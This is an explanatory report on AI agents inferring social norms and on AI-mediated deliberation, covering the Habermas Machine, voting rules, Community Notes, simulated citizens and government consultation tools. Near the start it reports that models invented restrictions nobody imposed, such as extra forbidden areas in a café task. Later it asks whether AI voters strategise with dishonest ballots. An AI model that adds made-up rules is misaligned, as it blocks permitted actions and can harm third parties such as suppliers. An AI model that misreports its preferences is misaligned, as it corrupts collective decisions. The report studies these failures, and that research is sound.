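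The hypotheses stopped improving early, too. For the stronger models, most of the progress came in the first 50 steps, although they went on breaking the norm and incurring penalties after that. Many of their final hypotheses also contained rules that didn't exist. In one café, Claude Opus 5 correctly worked out the shape of the queue, then added a compulsory exit route and several areas to keep out of. Of all the rules it wrote down across the 50 norms, 43% were inventions of this kind. (GPT-5.6 Sol did the sorting. It also graded how accurate the hypotheses were, and when 30 people checked a sample of those grades, they agreed with 70% and disagreed with 14%.)

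The model that invented so many rules probably still got the highest score because an unnecessary restriction does very little harm in this world. An agent that avoids a harmless patch of floor takes a slightly longer route and still succeeds. A purchasing agent that invented a rule against small suppliers would do more damage, and the suppliers might never find out why they had lost the business.

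Li and colleagues also tried to train the skill in a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, using 33 of the norms for training and the other 17 for testing. In the best method, the model practised both choosing permissible moves and judging whether other agents' moves were permissible. Joint success rose from 0 to 13.7%, or about 7 of 51 test episodes. Practising either task alone raised it to 2% at most. The trained models still hardly revised their hypotheses after watching others. A larger model might benefit more from the same training.

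### Copying everything

*Reading the Room* tests the same ability in conversation. The newcomer, a small model called Gemma-3 4B, works through 50 difficult multiple-choice questions alongside two other agents. If its messages follow a hidden norm, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji or writing "drendal" for "and", it can read the others' reasoning, which would help it answer. Otherwise, they send back only "No response." At first the newcomer mostly observes, but by the end it takes part in every round.

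Even with a memory of its last ten debates, the newcomer largely failed to follow the norms, and this was still true when the researchers replaced Gemma with a Claude Sonnet model. However, the researchers didn't mention norms in its instructions. They only told it to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others were unwilling to engage. In NormGym, by contrast, the model has to write down a hypothesis about the norm at every step, so the task itself reveals that a norm exists.

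The researchers then added what they call normative modules, which edit the newcomer's message before it goes out. They tried four designs:

- **Direct Edit** rewrites the message to match the patterns in the other agents' conversations.
- **Infer + Edit** first states the norm in a sentence or two and then applies it.
- **Contrastive** looks for differences between the other agents' messages and the newcomer's rejected ones.
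- **Theory of Mind** keeps estimates of what each agent believes the norm to be and how it enforces it.

All of this helped, but unevenly. Direct Edit did best, following the norm about 61% of the time. Modules running on Gemma 4 31B averaged 69%, compared with about 35% for those on the weaker GPT-5 Nano and Qwen3 8B. Norms that required adding a symbol or a fixed phrase were easiest and were followed 61% of the time, compared with only 17% for norms that required using a word an exact number of times. A model can learn that it must write "true" exactly twice and still miscount, so the low scores combine failures to learn a norm with failures to carry it out. Some differences are hard to explain. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B began its messages with the made-up word "gramblix" 62% of the time when the norm required it, but did so with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time.

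The researchers also gave individual agents habits that had nothing to do with the norm. In one debate, the norm was to include a lightning bolt. The Theory of Mind module correctly required the bolt, but it also required a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish", which were all other agents' habits. In general, systems that followed the true norm better also copied more irrelevant habits, though the modules that took sanctions into account copied somewhat fewer.

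Copying everything can be sensible. A new employee may dress like her colleagues until she learns which parts of the outfit are required. Direct Edit was also instructed to match the patterns it saw. The Contrastive module is better evidence of a real failure, because it was instructed to find the minimal rule that fitted the examples and still picked up irrelevant habits.

To make copying a disadvantage, the researchers limited messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet or setting out their reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. The newcomer and its module were both told about the limit. Accuracy and norm-following still fell sharply in nearly every combination of module and model, and both fell by more than half with Gemma 4 31B. A selective learner would have dropped the sonnet and kept the norm. *Reading the Room*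 cites comparable experiments in which preschool children do better, copying fewer pointless actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol was mostly not misled

Li and colleagues ran a similar check and got a more encouraging result. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move or always leaving by the same door. Sol still scored perfectly on six. It did worse on the other two, which both forbade using a particular door. In one of these, it took the pauses as a sign that agents were queueing and giving way to one another, and missed the rule about the door.

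This may be because Sol is a much stronger model than the ones in the debate modules. However, the systems in *Reading the Room* that were better at following norms copied more, which is a reason to doubt that explanation.

The difference in scoring probably matters as much. *Reading the Room* counts every copied habit, while NormGym counts violations of the true norm, so an agent that needlessly paused after every move would reach its seat late and still get full marks. Li and colleagues read Sol's hypotheses and found that it never mistook the habit for the norm. But an agent can avoid that mistake and still add the habit as an extra rule, and the models in NormGym often added extra rules. Li and colleagues also started with eight norms that Sol had already mastered, which made a good result more likely.

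NormGym also gives clearer feedback. A red X marks one move by one agent, whereas "No response." in the debates could refer to anything in a message of up to 200 words. But NormGym's version was harder in one respect, because all the other agents shared the irrelevant habit, so it looked just like a norm that everybody kept. In the debates, a careful observer could have noticed that an agent without the star still got answers.

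Putting Sol into the debates, or counting copied habits in NormGym, would show which explanation is right. For now, it seems that a strong model can usually identify a norm despite one distracting habit when the sanctions are clear. It is less certain that the model would also avoid copying the habit.

### Telling the agent the norm

In NormGym, telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm raised its score from 44.0% to 90.7%, a much bigger gain than the small model got from training. The result is the best experimental support so far for Hadfield's proposal to build institutions that agents can read. A community that wants agents to follow its norms should therefore write down the ones it can.

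This support is limited, because even when Sol knew the norm, it failed in about one episode in eleven. Each NormGym norm also fits into a sentence and needs little interpretation, whereas "don't give in to political pressure" needs a lot. Written rules can also differ from the ones people enforce. An agent that read only the staff handbook would arrive at nine in an office where everybody comes at ten. That mistake is harmless, but the agent might also miss an unwritten rule that its colleagues take very seriously.

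An agent could learn where to look for norms, which is a smaller problem than inferring each one from scratch. *Normative Modules* (2024) describes an agent that learns which classification institution its community follows and then uses that institution's labels to choose its actions. An agent that had learned this could also ask the institution for a ruling when in doubt.

Both tests are also easier than real communities because the norm never changes and everyone who enforces it does so reliably. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), an earlier study of software agents, goes further and assumes that all the agents know which events are sanctions. People often punish each other with silence or a slow reply, so a purchasing agent that hears nothing from a supplier for a week may not be able to tell whether it has offended someone or the supplier is on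 holiday. Changing norms could be a particular problem for models whose hypotheses settle after 50 steps, since they might keep following a norm that the community had dropped.

Other differences make the tests harder than real life. Real norms are rarely as strange as "drendal". A language model already has a good idea of how people behave in offices and hospitals, and *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* suggests using that knowledge as a starting guess, which the agent then corrects from what it observes. The new member of staff at the care home can also ask a colleague, whereas the newcomer in NormGym can only move or wait. To ask at the right moments, an agent would need to recognise when its guess was uncertain.

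## Turning many opinions into one statement with AI

Agents follow a norm much more reliably when somebody tells them what it is, but a community first has to agree on what to write down. Suppose a town wants a rule for what purchasing agents should do when they come across an unproven allegation about a supplier. It could ask residents to write in, but somebody would then have to make sense of hundreds of conflicting responses. It could also hold a vote, but that would only cover the options on the ballot. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, where voters could not choose a compromise between the status quo and a clean break with the European Union, however popular one might have been.

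Language models can draft compromises that nobody has proposed and can predict who would accept them. The best-known system that does this is the Habermas Machine, built by researchers at Google DeepMind. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, used this procedure:

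1. Each member of a small group, usually five people, privately writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads all the paragraphs and drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the 16 candidates, judging by what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several winning statements.
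5. The participants read these statements and rank them themselves. The same voting rule picks the group's choice.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of that choice. The machine uses the critiques to produce revised statements, and the group ranks those.
7. Everyone says whether they prefer the original winner or the revised one.

The whole round takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never talk to each other.

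The model in step 3 learns from earlier participants' rankings, using the same formula as the reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback. But the Habermas Machine makes a separate prediction for each person, then combines the predictions by a vote, rather than producing one pooled score. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that this simulated election contributed most to people's approval of the statements.

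### Counting votes that nobody has cast

Suppose the town's machine has drafted three statements about unproven allegations:

- **A:** Agents should ignore an allegation until a court upholds it.
- **B:** Agents should ask the supplier to respond and then refer the case to a person.
- **C:** Agents should stop buying from the supplier at once.

It predicts these rankings for nine residents:

| Residents | Predicted ranking |
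|---|---|
| 4 | A > B > C |
| 3 | C > B > A |
| 2 | B > C > A |

If only first choices counted, A would win with four votes and B would come last with two. The Schulze method instead compares the statements in pairs. Five of the nine residents prefer B to A, and six prefer B to C. B beats each of the others, so it wins.

The Schulze method also handles near-duplicates, which a language model is likely to produce. Suppose the model drafts a fourth statement nearly identical to A, and A's four supporters split evenly between the two versions. If only first choices counted, C would now win with three votes. Under the Schulze method, B still wins because it beats every other statement head-to-head.

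Now suppose the model predicts C > A > B for a resident whose real ranking is C > B > A. This error moves one vote from B to A in the comparison between them and creates a cycle, in which A beats B 5–4, B beats C 6–3, and C beats A 5–4.

The Schulze method handles cycles by comparing chains of victories, rating each chain by its weakest link. A beats B directly with 5 votes. B has a chain back to A through C, with links of 6 and 5, so its strength is also 5. C drops out because B beats it with 6 votes and C's chain back to B has a strength of only 5. A and B therefore tie, and a tie-break has to decide whether the residents see the statement that most of them prefer.

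Showing people several statements makes such errors less serious, but the errors may still affect some people more than others. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn that models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or another language. They suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings.

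### What the 2024 experiments found

In all, 5,734 UK residents took part in the experiments. Most came from an online crowdsourcing platform, so the full sample didn't match the UK population.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to act as mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words to the mediators' 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no clear difference in how fairly the statements summarised the group's opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

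The machine did modestly better than amateur mediators, and professional mediators might have done better. Neither the machine nor the mediators revised their statements in this experiment. The machine's practical advantage is speed, since it took seconds and the mediators took several minutes.

Critiques improved the statements. In the main experiments, participants preferred the revised version to the original 64% to 68% of the time. This preference could have come from the extra work they had put in by then, so the researchers ran another 50 groups as a check. Everyone in these groups wrote critiques, but the machine used the critiques to write only some of the new statements. Participants ranked those statements above the others.

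Groups were also less divided afterwards. The researchers subtracted the percentage of members on one side of a question from the percentage on the other, so a group split 4–1 scored 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In the first of three main samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. Scores didn't change in a comparison sample whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. But that sample also skipped the critiques, so either the group statements or the extra round of writing could explain the difference. Opinions converged to a similar degree when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that mediation has this effect whether a human or an AI does it.

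To measure how much weight minorities got, the researchers converted each text into a vector and located it on a line between agreement and disagreement. Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average. The first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29, and the revised ones gave them 0.36. The participants moved the other way, however. The majority gained members in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority did so in 20% to 26%. A minority could thus gain influence over the text while losing some of its own supporters. (The measure is rough. Its correlation with people's own ratings of their position was 0.64.)

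In the last experiment, 200 people who did match the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, income and region discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions, without hearing expert testimony. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. Good arguments or a slant in the model could cause dozens of separate groups to shift in the same direction. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that saw more slanted statements changed their minds more and found no significant link, though a test of this size could miss a small one.

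No independent team seems to have repeated the comparison with human mediators, and the nearest follow-ups test something slightly different. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), a language model facilitated live chats in which groups of three decided how to allocate money to charities. Participants were about equally satisfied, and felt about equally heard, with or without the model. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, although they hadn't seen what the AI could produce.

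### Statements that are too vague to use

The easiest way to write a statement that everyone approves is to make it vague. "Agents should treat suppliers fairly" would probably satisfy all nine residents, because each could read it as supporting their own position. This vagueness would be a particular problem for a normative institution, because buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model join a boycott only if they expect others to read the ruling as they do.

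Tessler and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a machine trained to win approval might produce short, bland statements for large groups, even though it didn't for groups of five. They propose working in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement of common ground for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, then for all ten clusters together. Anyone could inspect the statements at each stage. But each stage adds a round of compromise, so the final text might be even blander, though nobody has tested this yet.

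The best evidence on blandness comes from Habermolt, a public platform inspired by the Habermas Machine. Each user's AI agent writes opinions, proposes statements and ranks other agents' statements on the user's behalf, and the Schulze method picks the winner. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compared the platform's method with nine other ways of producing a statement, using ten of the platform's deliberations. Two language models judged how well each statement represented the agents' views and rated how actionable it was from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (drafted policy).

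The platform's own method was the most representative, but it scored only 2.2 and 1.5 for actionability. A single model that had read all the opinions and been told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues conclude that designers have to trade representativeness against actionability, but their two judges differed on the size of the trade-off. Each judge compared the specific statement with an ordinary one-shot summary and decided which better represented each agent. One judge chose the specific statement 26% of the time, and the other chose it 87% of the time, almost as often as it chose the platform's own. By the second judge's figures, being specific makes a statement only slightly less representative. It would be worth asking the human users which statement represents them better.

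Some critics object to the goal of consensus itself. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never meant deliberation to be organised around consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to argue as they see fit. Tessler and colleagues answer that common ground can include an agreed account of a disagreement. For example, a statement could record that the town agrees suppliers should get a chance to respond but disagrees about whether to keep buying from them in the meantime, so an agent would at least know to ask the suppliers for a response first.

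### Polis, bridging rules and generative social choice

Other methods start from different information and aim at different results:

| Method | What people provide | How the method chooses | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Written opinions, critiques and rankings | Drafts statements and holds a simulated election | A candidate that beats all the others will win, if the predicted rankings are right |
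| Polis | Short statements and votes on other people's | Groups people who vote alike and finds what unites or divides the groups | Nothing formal |
| Community Notes | Ratings of notes | Favours notes with support from people who usually disagree | Nothing formal |
| Generative social choice | Free-text answers to a survey | Writes several statements, each for an equal share of the people | Large groups with a shared view get some representation, if the predictions are right |

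Polis is an online platform that Taiwan, among others, has used in national policymaking. Participants cast their own votes, but only on statements that somebody has submitted. The result is a map of opinion, which someone still has to turn into a rule.

Community Notes lets users of X, formerly Twitter, write notes that add context to posts and rate each other's notes. In March 2022 the platform replaced majority rule with a bridging rule, which looks for agreement between people with different viewpoints. The rule estimates those viewpoints from past ratings, using a formula along these lines:

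expected rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 10 have a viewpoint of −1, and set aside the average and the raters' generosity. Everyone in the large group rates the first note helpful (1), and everyone in the small group rates it unhelpful (0). The formula fits these ratings with a slant of 0.5 and a helpfulness of 0.5. A second note gets approval from 70% of each group, which gives it a slant of 0 and a helpfulness of 0.7. Majority rule favours the first note, by 90% to 70%, but the bridging rule favours the second. (The real system also adjusts its estimates to be cautious.)

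Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) report in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* that polarisation decreased after the change. But the rule can bridge only the divisions it measures. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) found a second, largely independent division among raters, which may reflect how much they trust institutions. A note can therefore win support from both left and right while appealing mainly to people on one side of this second division. Small language communities have too few raters for the rule to bridge any division. Notes without broad agreement remain visible only to contributors, as *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) explains.

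Generative social choice produces several statements, which may contradict each other. Suppose 100 people want a list of five statements, so each statement represents 20 people. A language model writes the statement that satisfies its 20th most satisfied reader as much as possible. The process adds this statement to the list, sets aside the 20 people who like it most, and repeats with the remaining people until everyone has a statement.

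Fish and colleagues prove that the result has a property they call balanced justified representation. In this example, imagine 20 people who would all rate some statement at least 4 out of 5. The property rules out giving every one of them a statement that they rate below 4. More generally, let there be n people and k statements, let uᵢ(α) be person i's rating of statement α, and let ω(i) be the statement assigned to person i. Then there is no group S of at least n/k people, no statement α and no threshold θ for which

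uᵢ(α) ≥ θ and uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for everyone in S.

The proof starts from the first time the process sets aside one of the 20 people. Until then all of them were available, so the model could have written the statement they share. The statement it did write must have been at least as good for its own top 20 readers, so all of those readers, including the person set aside, rate it at least 4.

The property protects only one member of the group, so the other 19 could still get statements they dislike, and it guarantees nothing to a group of 19. It also requires perfect predictions. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a follow-up also called *Generative Social Choice*, prove a version that weakens gradually as the model makes larger errors. Their version also limits the total length of the list and divides the words in proportion to support. If nine people in ten hold one view, statements expressing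 it must fill nine tenths of the space, because giving each view a statement of equal length would make opinion look evenly split.

Fish and colleagues tried their method on abortion policy. They drew five statements from the answers of 100 US residents, then assigned one of the five to each person in a new sample of 100. In the new sample, 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". That is impressive on such a divisive subject, but an agent can't follow five conflicting statements, so the method is better suited to informing a rule-making body about people's views than to writing the rule.

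### From predicted votes to simulated people

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the Habermas Machine infers people's preferences among candidate statements without asking them. But they have just written down their opinions, and they vote on the finalists. On Habermolt, by contrast, an agent can join a discussion its user has never heard of and write an opinion from its stored memory of that user.

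Agents wrote more similar opinions from memory than after interviewing their users on the topic (average similarity 0.745 versus 0.649). The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from interviews. But in one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase, which suggests that their opinions reflected the language model's tendencies more than their users' views.

*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for policymakers that represents simulated stakeholders rather than users. A language model identifies who has a stake in a policy and creates a persona for each, with a demographic background and a set of values. The personas make proposals and object to one another's. A persona must quote the argument it objects to, and it concedes any objection it leaves unanswered. If the personas don't agree, the system reports the disagreement, along with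 each side's reasons and an assessment of the proposals by several standards, such as the UN Sustainable Development Goals.

This avoids hiding a conflict behind vague wording. But the conflict is between personas, and Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn against treating the results as a consultation with the population. They also note that later stages can't recover a voice missing from the original list of personas. They describe a way to test the system on past policy debates but give no figures for how well it performs.

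In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) measured how well simulated citizens match real ones by giving 640 Korean personas eight policy questions from national surveys. The personas' answers differed from those of the matching demographic groups by 29 percentage points on average. When the survey showed one group favouring a position more than another, the personas got the direction right in only 49 of 110 comparisons. They were also too uniform. Two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region gave identical answers to a question nearly half the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people.

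The researchers then had personas debate in groups of six, and between 35% and 50% changed sides. Much of this change didn't depend on anything the other personas had said. With five of the six language models tested, the groups reached nearly the same outcome when each persona could see only its own earlier contributions. Personas built from the records of 498 real survey respondents also failed to reproduce a 2017 deliberative poll on two nuclear reactors, missing both the panel's initial opinions and how those opinions changed.

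*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that simulated groups agreed more than human ones. One possible reason is that the agents, unlike some people, almost never stayed silent.

Jang and colleagues think simulated debates are more useful for finding arguments, since the number of distinct reasons their personas gave nearly doubled during the debate. Before writing to residents, a town could run one to check that its briefing material hadn't missed an important objection, but it would still have to ask the residents how many agreed.

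### People who don't say what they really think

The Habermas Machine assumes that people are sincere, but its rankings prevent one kind of exaggeration. In a system that adds up ratings, a resident could gain influence by claiming to hate an option far more than anyone else does, whereas in a ranking the most they can do is put it last.

Putting an option last can be enough, though. Suppose four residents still think A > B > C, but three of the others now think B > A > C and two think C > B > A. If everyone is honest, B wins, because it beats A 5–4 and C 7–2. But the four who prefer A could pretend that B is their last choice by ranking A > C > B. C would then beat B 6–3, while A would still beat C 7–2 and B would still beat A 5–4. A's chain to B through C would have a strength of 6, and B's direct win over A a strength of only 5, so A would win.

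In the Habermas Machine's simulated election, they would have to write paragraphs that misled the model into predicting this ranking. That is harder than filling in a ballot, but Tessler and colleagues expect that some people could learn to do it with practice. AI representatives might be even better at it. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) describes a way to test this. The test lists every ballot a language model could cast and checks whether the model finds one that gets it a better result than voting honestly.

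Bridging rules have a similar weakness. *Gaming Consensus* found that a small number of coordinated raters could make some low-quality notes on X appear to have support from both sides. The researchers have since added countermeasures to the live system. Suppliers would have a financial motive to try something like this on a standard for purchasing agents.

### Should a language model have any part in the decision?

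Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, would keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions, even if participants were honest and predictions were accurate. They argue that some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves. For example, a resident whose agent argues on her behalf hasn't taken part in the argument, even if the agent made exactly the points she would have made. They also argue that people with unequal power and deep moral disagreements need fair and transparent decision procedures to reconcile their competing interests. They see a better role for language models in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, organise and hold their leaders to account.

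Tessler and colleagues reply that the machine's statements are only proposals, which participants can criticise, revise, approve or reject. This is a good answer for the system they tested, because participants wrote the opinions, ranked the shortlisted statements and changed the text through their critiques, while the machine mainly drafted the statements.

The right to approve or amend a statement protects people less when they can't see what the AI left out. In the town's election, a single wrong prediction could lead residents to approve A without learning that B existed. The right to amend also matters less if people don't use it. Habermolt lets users edit anything their agents write and sends them a weekly email suggesting something to check. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions through the platform, 8 had ever revised one, though some of the others may have been happy with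 what their agents wrote. When a user corrects an opinion, the platform can't tell whether the agent got it wrong or the user changed their mind. Suppliers affected by the town's standard may have had no chance to approve or amend it.

Someone also has to choose how the AI weighs people's preferences. Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the Habermas Machine has a particular idea of deliberative democracy built into it. An earlier version let its developers choose between giving everyone's preferences equal weight and considering only the most dissatisfied person, and the two rules could produce very different statements from the same opinions. In Ostrom's terms, this is a constitutional choice, which the developers made for the experiments. A town could make it for itself, ideally before anyone knows which rule would favour their side.

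## AI in citizens' assemblies and public consultations

Even when most of the town's residents accept a statement, the council has to decide whether to adopt it as a rule. Before that, somebody had to decide to ask residents the question. Governments commonly organise the stage between these two decisions as either a public consultation or a citizens' assembly. Anyone who hears about a consultation can send in comments. An assembly is a smaller group of residents, chosen by lottery, who study an issue and make recommendations.

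### From the question to the official reply

AI can help at every stage, but each stage also involves a decision that people need to make themselves:

| Stage | What AI can do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Group residents' complaints and suggest questions | Which question to ask |
| Selection | Balance a sample by age, income or district | Which groups the sample must reflect |
| Briefing | Simplify, translate and answer questions | Which evidence and experts to include |
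| Discussion | Share out speaking time and take notes | What to argue, and whether to change their minds |
| Synthesis | Sort comments and draft statements | Which themes matter, and whether a draft is fair |
| Recommendation | Point out gaps and contradictions | What to recommend |
| Official response | Match each recommendation to a reply | Whether to adopt it, and what reasons to give |

The choice of question can limit what a consultation finds. If the council asks "How should purchasing agents check allegations against suppliers?", even a perfect summary of the replies may not show that most residents would rather not have such agents.

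Software can help balance the membership of a citizens' assembly, but it can only choose among people who reply to the invitation. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* describes an assembly on youth homelessness in Deschutes County, Oregon, whose organisers wrote to 12,500 residents to fill 30 places. During the assembly, AI transcribed and sorted the discussions for the facilitators, and the delegates made 23 recommendations.

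During briefing and discussion, AI can help people who find official language difficult. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* suggests that it can also turn a personal story into the kind of argument officials expect. Some of the story may be lost. If a baker describes how a false rumour emptied her shop, "supports a right of reply for suppliers" is an accurate summary, but it leaves out what might have persuaded other participants.

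Many processes fail at the last stage. In a 2023 OECD survey, only just over a third of people thought their government would change a policy that a majority opposed. AI could list the recommendations the council hasn't answered, but it can't make it respond.

### Fishkin's trilemma

The political scientist James Fishkin argued that democratic procedures struggle to achieve political equality, mass participation and deliberation at the same time. A referendum counts everyone's vote equally but doesn't require anyone to think the issue through. An online forum lets many people argue, but those with more time or better organisation can dominate it. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people discuss an issue and answer the same questions before and afterwards. They get an equal and informed say, but everyone else is left out. Tessler and colleagues use Fishkin's trilemma to assess AI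 mediation.

AI helps most with the conflict between mass participation and deliberation. Practitioners recommend discussion groups of six to eight people. A town of 60,000 would need 7,500 groups of eight and could not find that many human facilitators. Software could run all the groups at once and summarize everything they produced. But each resident would still hear directly from only seven others and would learn what the rest of the town thought from the summary, so its accuracy would matter more as more people took part.

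The conflict between mass participation and equality is harder to ease. Translation and speech-to-text tools remove some barriers, but people also need a free evening and a reason to attend. If the town invites everyone, the people with the most time and the strongest opinions are the most likely to come. The town could pay people to attend or require them to, but those are political choices that don't depend on AI.

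### Fifty cases in 22 countries

The broadest survey of what governments actually do is the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), a study carried out with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. The researchers gathered 50 cases from 22 countries and sorted them into nine uses. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), a shorter version of the study, gives the counts:

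| Use | What the tool does | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sense-making | Sorts and summarises comments | 15 |
| Virtual assistance | Answers people's questions in a chat | 9 |
| Translation | Lets people take part in their own language | 8 |
| Facilitation | Helps run live discussions | 2–4 |
| Moderation | Filters out spam and abuse | 2–4 |
| Transcription | Turns speech into text, or text into speech | 2–4 |
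| Simulation | Pictures the possible results of a policy | 2–4 |
| Participation architecture | Shapes a whole platform around constructive debate, as Polis does | 2–4 |
| Information development | Drafts text and images and adapts them for different audiences | 2–4 |

The counts add up to 50, so each case seems to be listed under only one use, although many of the tools do several things. The researchers found the cases through desk research and warn that their findings don't generalise to other uses of AI in participation, so the table doesn't show how common each use is among governments as a whole. Most of the adoption the researchers found was ad hoc or in pilot projects.

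The study didn't measure whether the tools improved decisions. The few results it reports from individual projects are mostly about effort. For example, the consultation team in Cambridge, England, estimated that an AI tool halved the time needed to analyse residents' comments on neighbourhood design. In an experiment on Madrid's participation platform, language software reduced information overload, but its summaries of comments needed more work.

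The study misleadingly describes the Habermas Machine experiments as a "virtual assembly" of 5,734 people, but the participants were in many separate small groups.

### Sorting 50,000 comments about water

Sense-making is a popular use of AI because the work is slow for people to do. The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, and analysing one with 30,000 responses typically takes 25 analysts three months. Its AI tool, Consult, first proposes a list of themes. According to the government's evaluation of the tool, officials can add, edit or remove themes before Consult assigns each response to one or more of them.

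French, Ryall and colleagues (2026), in *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*, tested Consult on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. It got an F1 score of 0.76. This score combines precision (P), the share of the tool's labels that are correct, with recall (R), the share of the correct labels that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If precision and recall are equal, a score of 0.76 means that Consult finds 76 of every 100 correct labels and adds 24 wrong ones. It still ranked the themes by popularity in almost the same order as the expert reviewers. Missed and wrong labels can cancel out in the totals, but that doesn't help a person whose comment was put under the wrong theme. Mistakes also matter more for a theme that only ten people raised. The OECD notes that Consult had trouble identifying missing themes, and a rare but important objection would be among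 those.

Reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged for 60% of the responses, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. They were checking labels the tool had already chosen, so they may have accepted some doubtful ones.

The government later used Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses to the Independent Water Commission's review of the water industry. Horton (2025) reports that the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, after which experts spent 22 hours checking it. Government Technology's *AI tool helping to save taxpayers' money* reports that Consult's results matched those of at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other 55% of the time.

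That comparison favors the tool, which had two chances to find a match. If agreement means choosing the same themes, Consult could match at most one group in the 45% of cases where the two groups disagreed. It must therefore have matched both in at least 83 − 45 = 38% of cases, and at most 55%. Its average agreement with a single group was then between (83 + 38) / 2 and (83 + 55) / 2, or roughly 60% to 69%. This is still higher than the groups' 55% agreement with each other, but by a smaller margin.

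The commission's experts used the sorted responses to write their recommendations, and the review informed the government's decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. Consult did not write the recommendations or make the decision.

### Taiwan's assembly on deepfakes and false information

In early 2024, scammers in Taiwan were using faked videos of celebrities to sell bogus investments. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs organised an online assembly on how large platforms should deal with false information, and describes it in *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*. The ministry sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers and got 1,760 valid replies, fewer than one in a hundred. On the afternoon of 23 March, 447 people met in 44 online groups to discuss policy options and question experts.

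The organisers balanced the sample by age, sex and region, but not by education, and about 88% of participants had a degree. They also wanted about half of participants to need a computer or the internet at work, as in the workforce, but 93% did.

Software managed the speaking turns, encouraged quieter members and produced live transcripts. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, emphasises that AI only facilitated and that participants had to convince the nine others at their table before an idea could go further. Participants rated the discussions 8.1 out of 10 for equal participation but only 7.0 for covering the important aspects of the topics, which suggests that it is easier to automate turn-taking than to make sure a group discusses what matters.

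Participants became more cautious about most proposals. Support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell from 83% to 56%, and support for heavy fines from 90% to 86%. One question was whether platforms or the government should take the lead. Afterwards, 85% agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility, and 86% agreed that the government should. At least 71% must have agreed with both, so the ministry still had to decide which should lead.

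In April, the ministry discussed the results with international AI companies, which presented their tools for watermarking and detecting AI-generated content. The ministry also noted that the results matched an anti-fraud bill that the cabinet had recently drafted. The legislature passed the act in July. Under the rules that followed, platforms could be fined up to NT$25 million (about US$780,000) if they failed to remove a fraudulent advertisement within 24 hours of an official notice, the Taipei Times (2024) reported. In 2025 the ministry fined Meta NT$15 million under the act for incomplete information about advertisers, according to TRT World's *Taiwan fines Meta with over $512,000 for lacking advertiser transparency* (2025).

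The ministry's report gives levels of support for separate proposals and records no vote on them as a bundle, and the act passed almost four months after the assembly. Tang's account is simpler. It says that more than 85% of the assembly were happy with a bundle of policies, that the bundle became law two months later, and that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94%.

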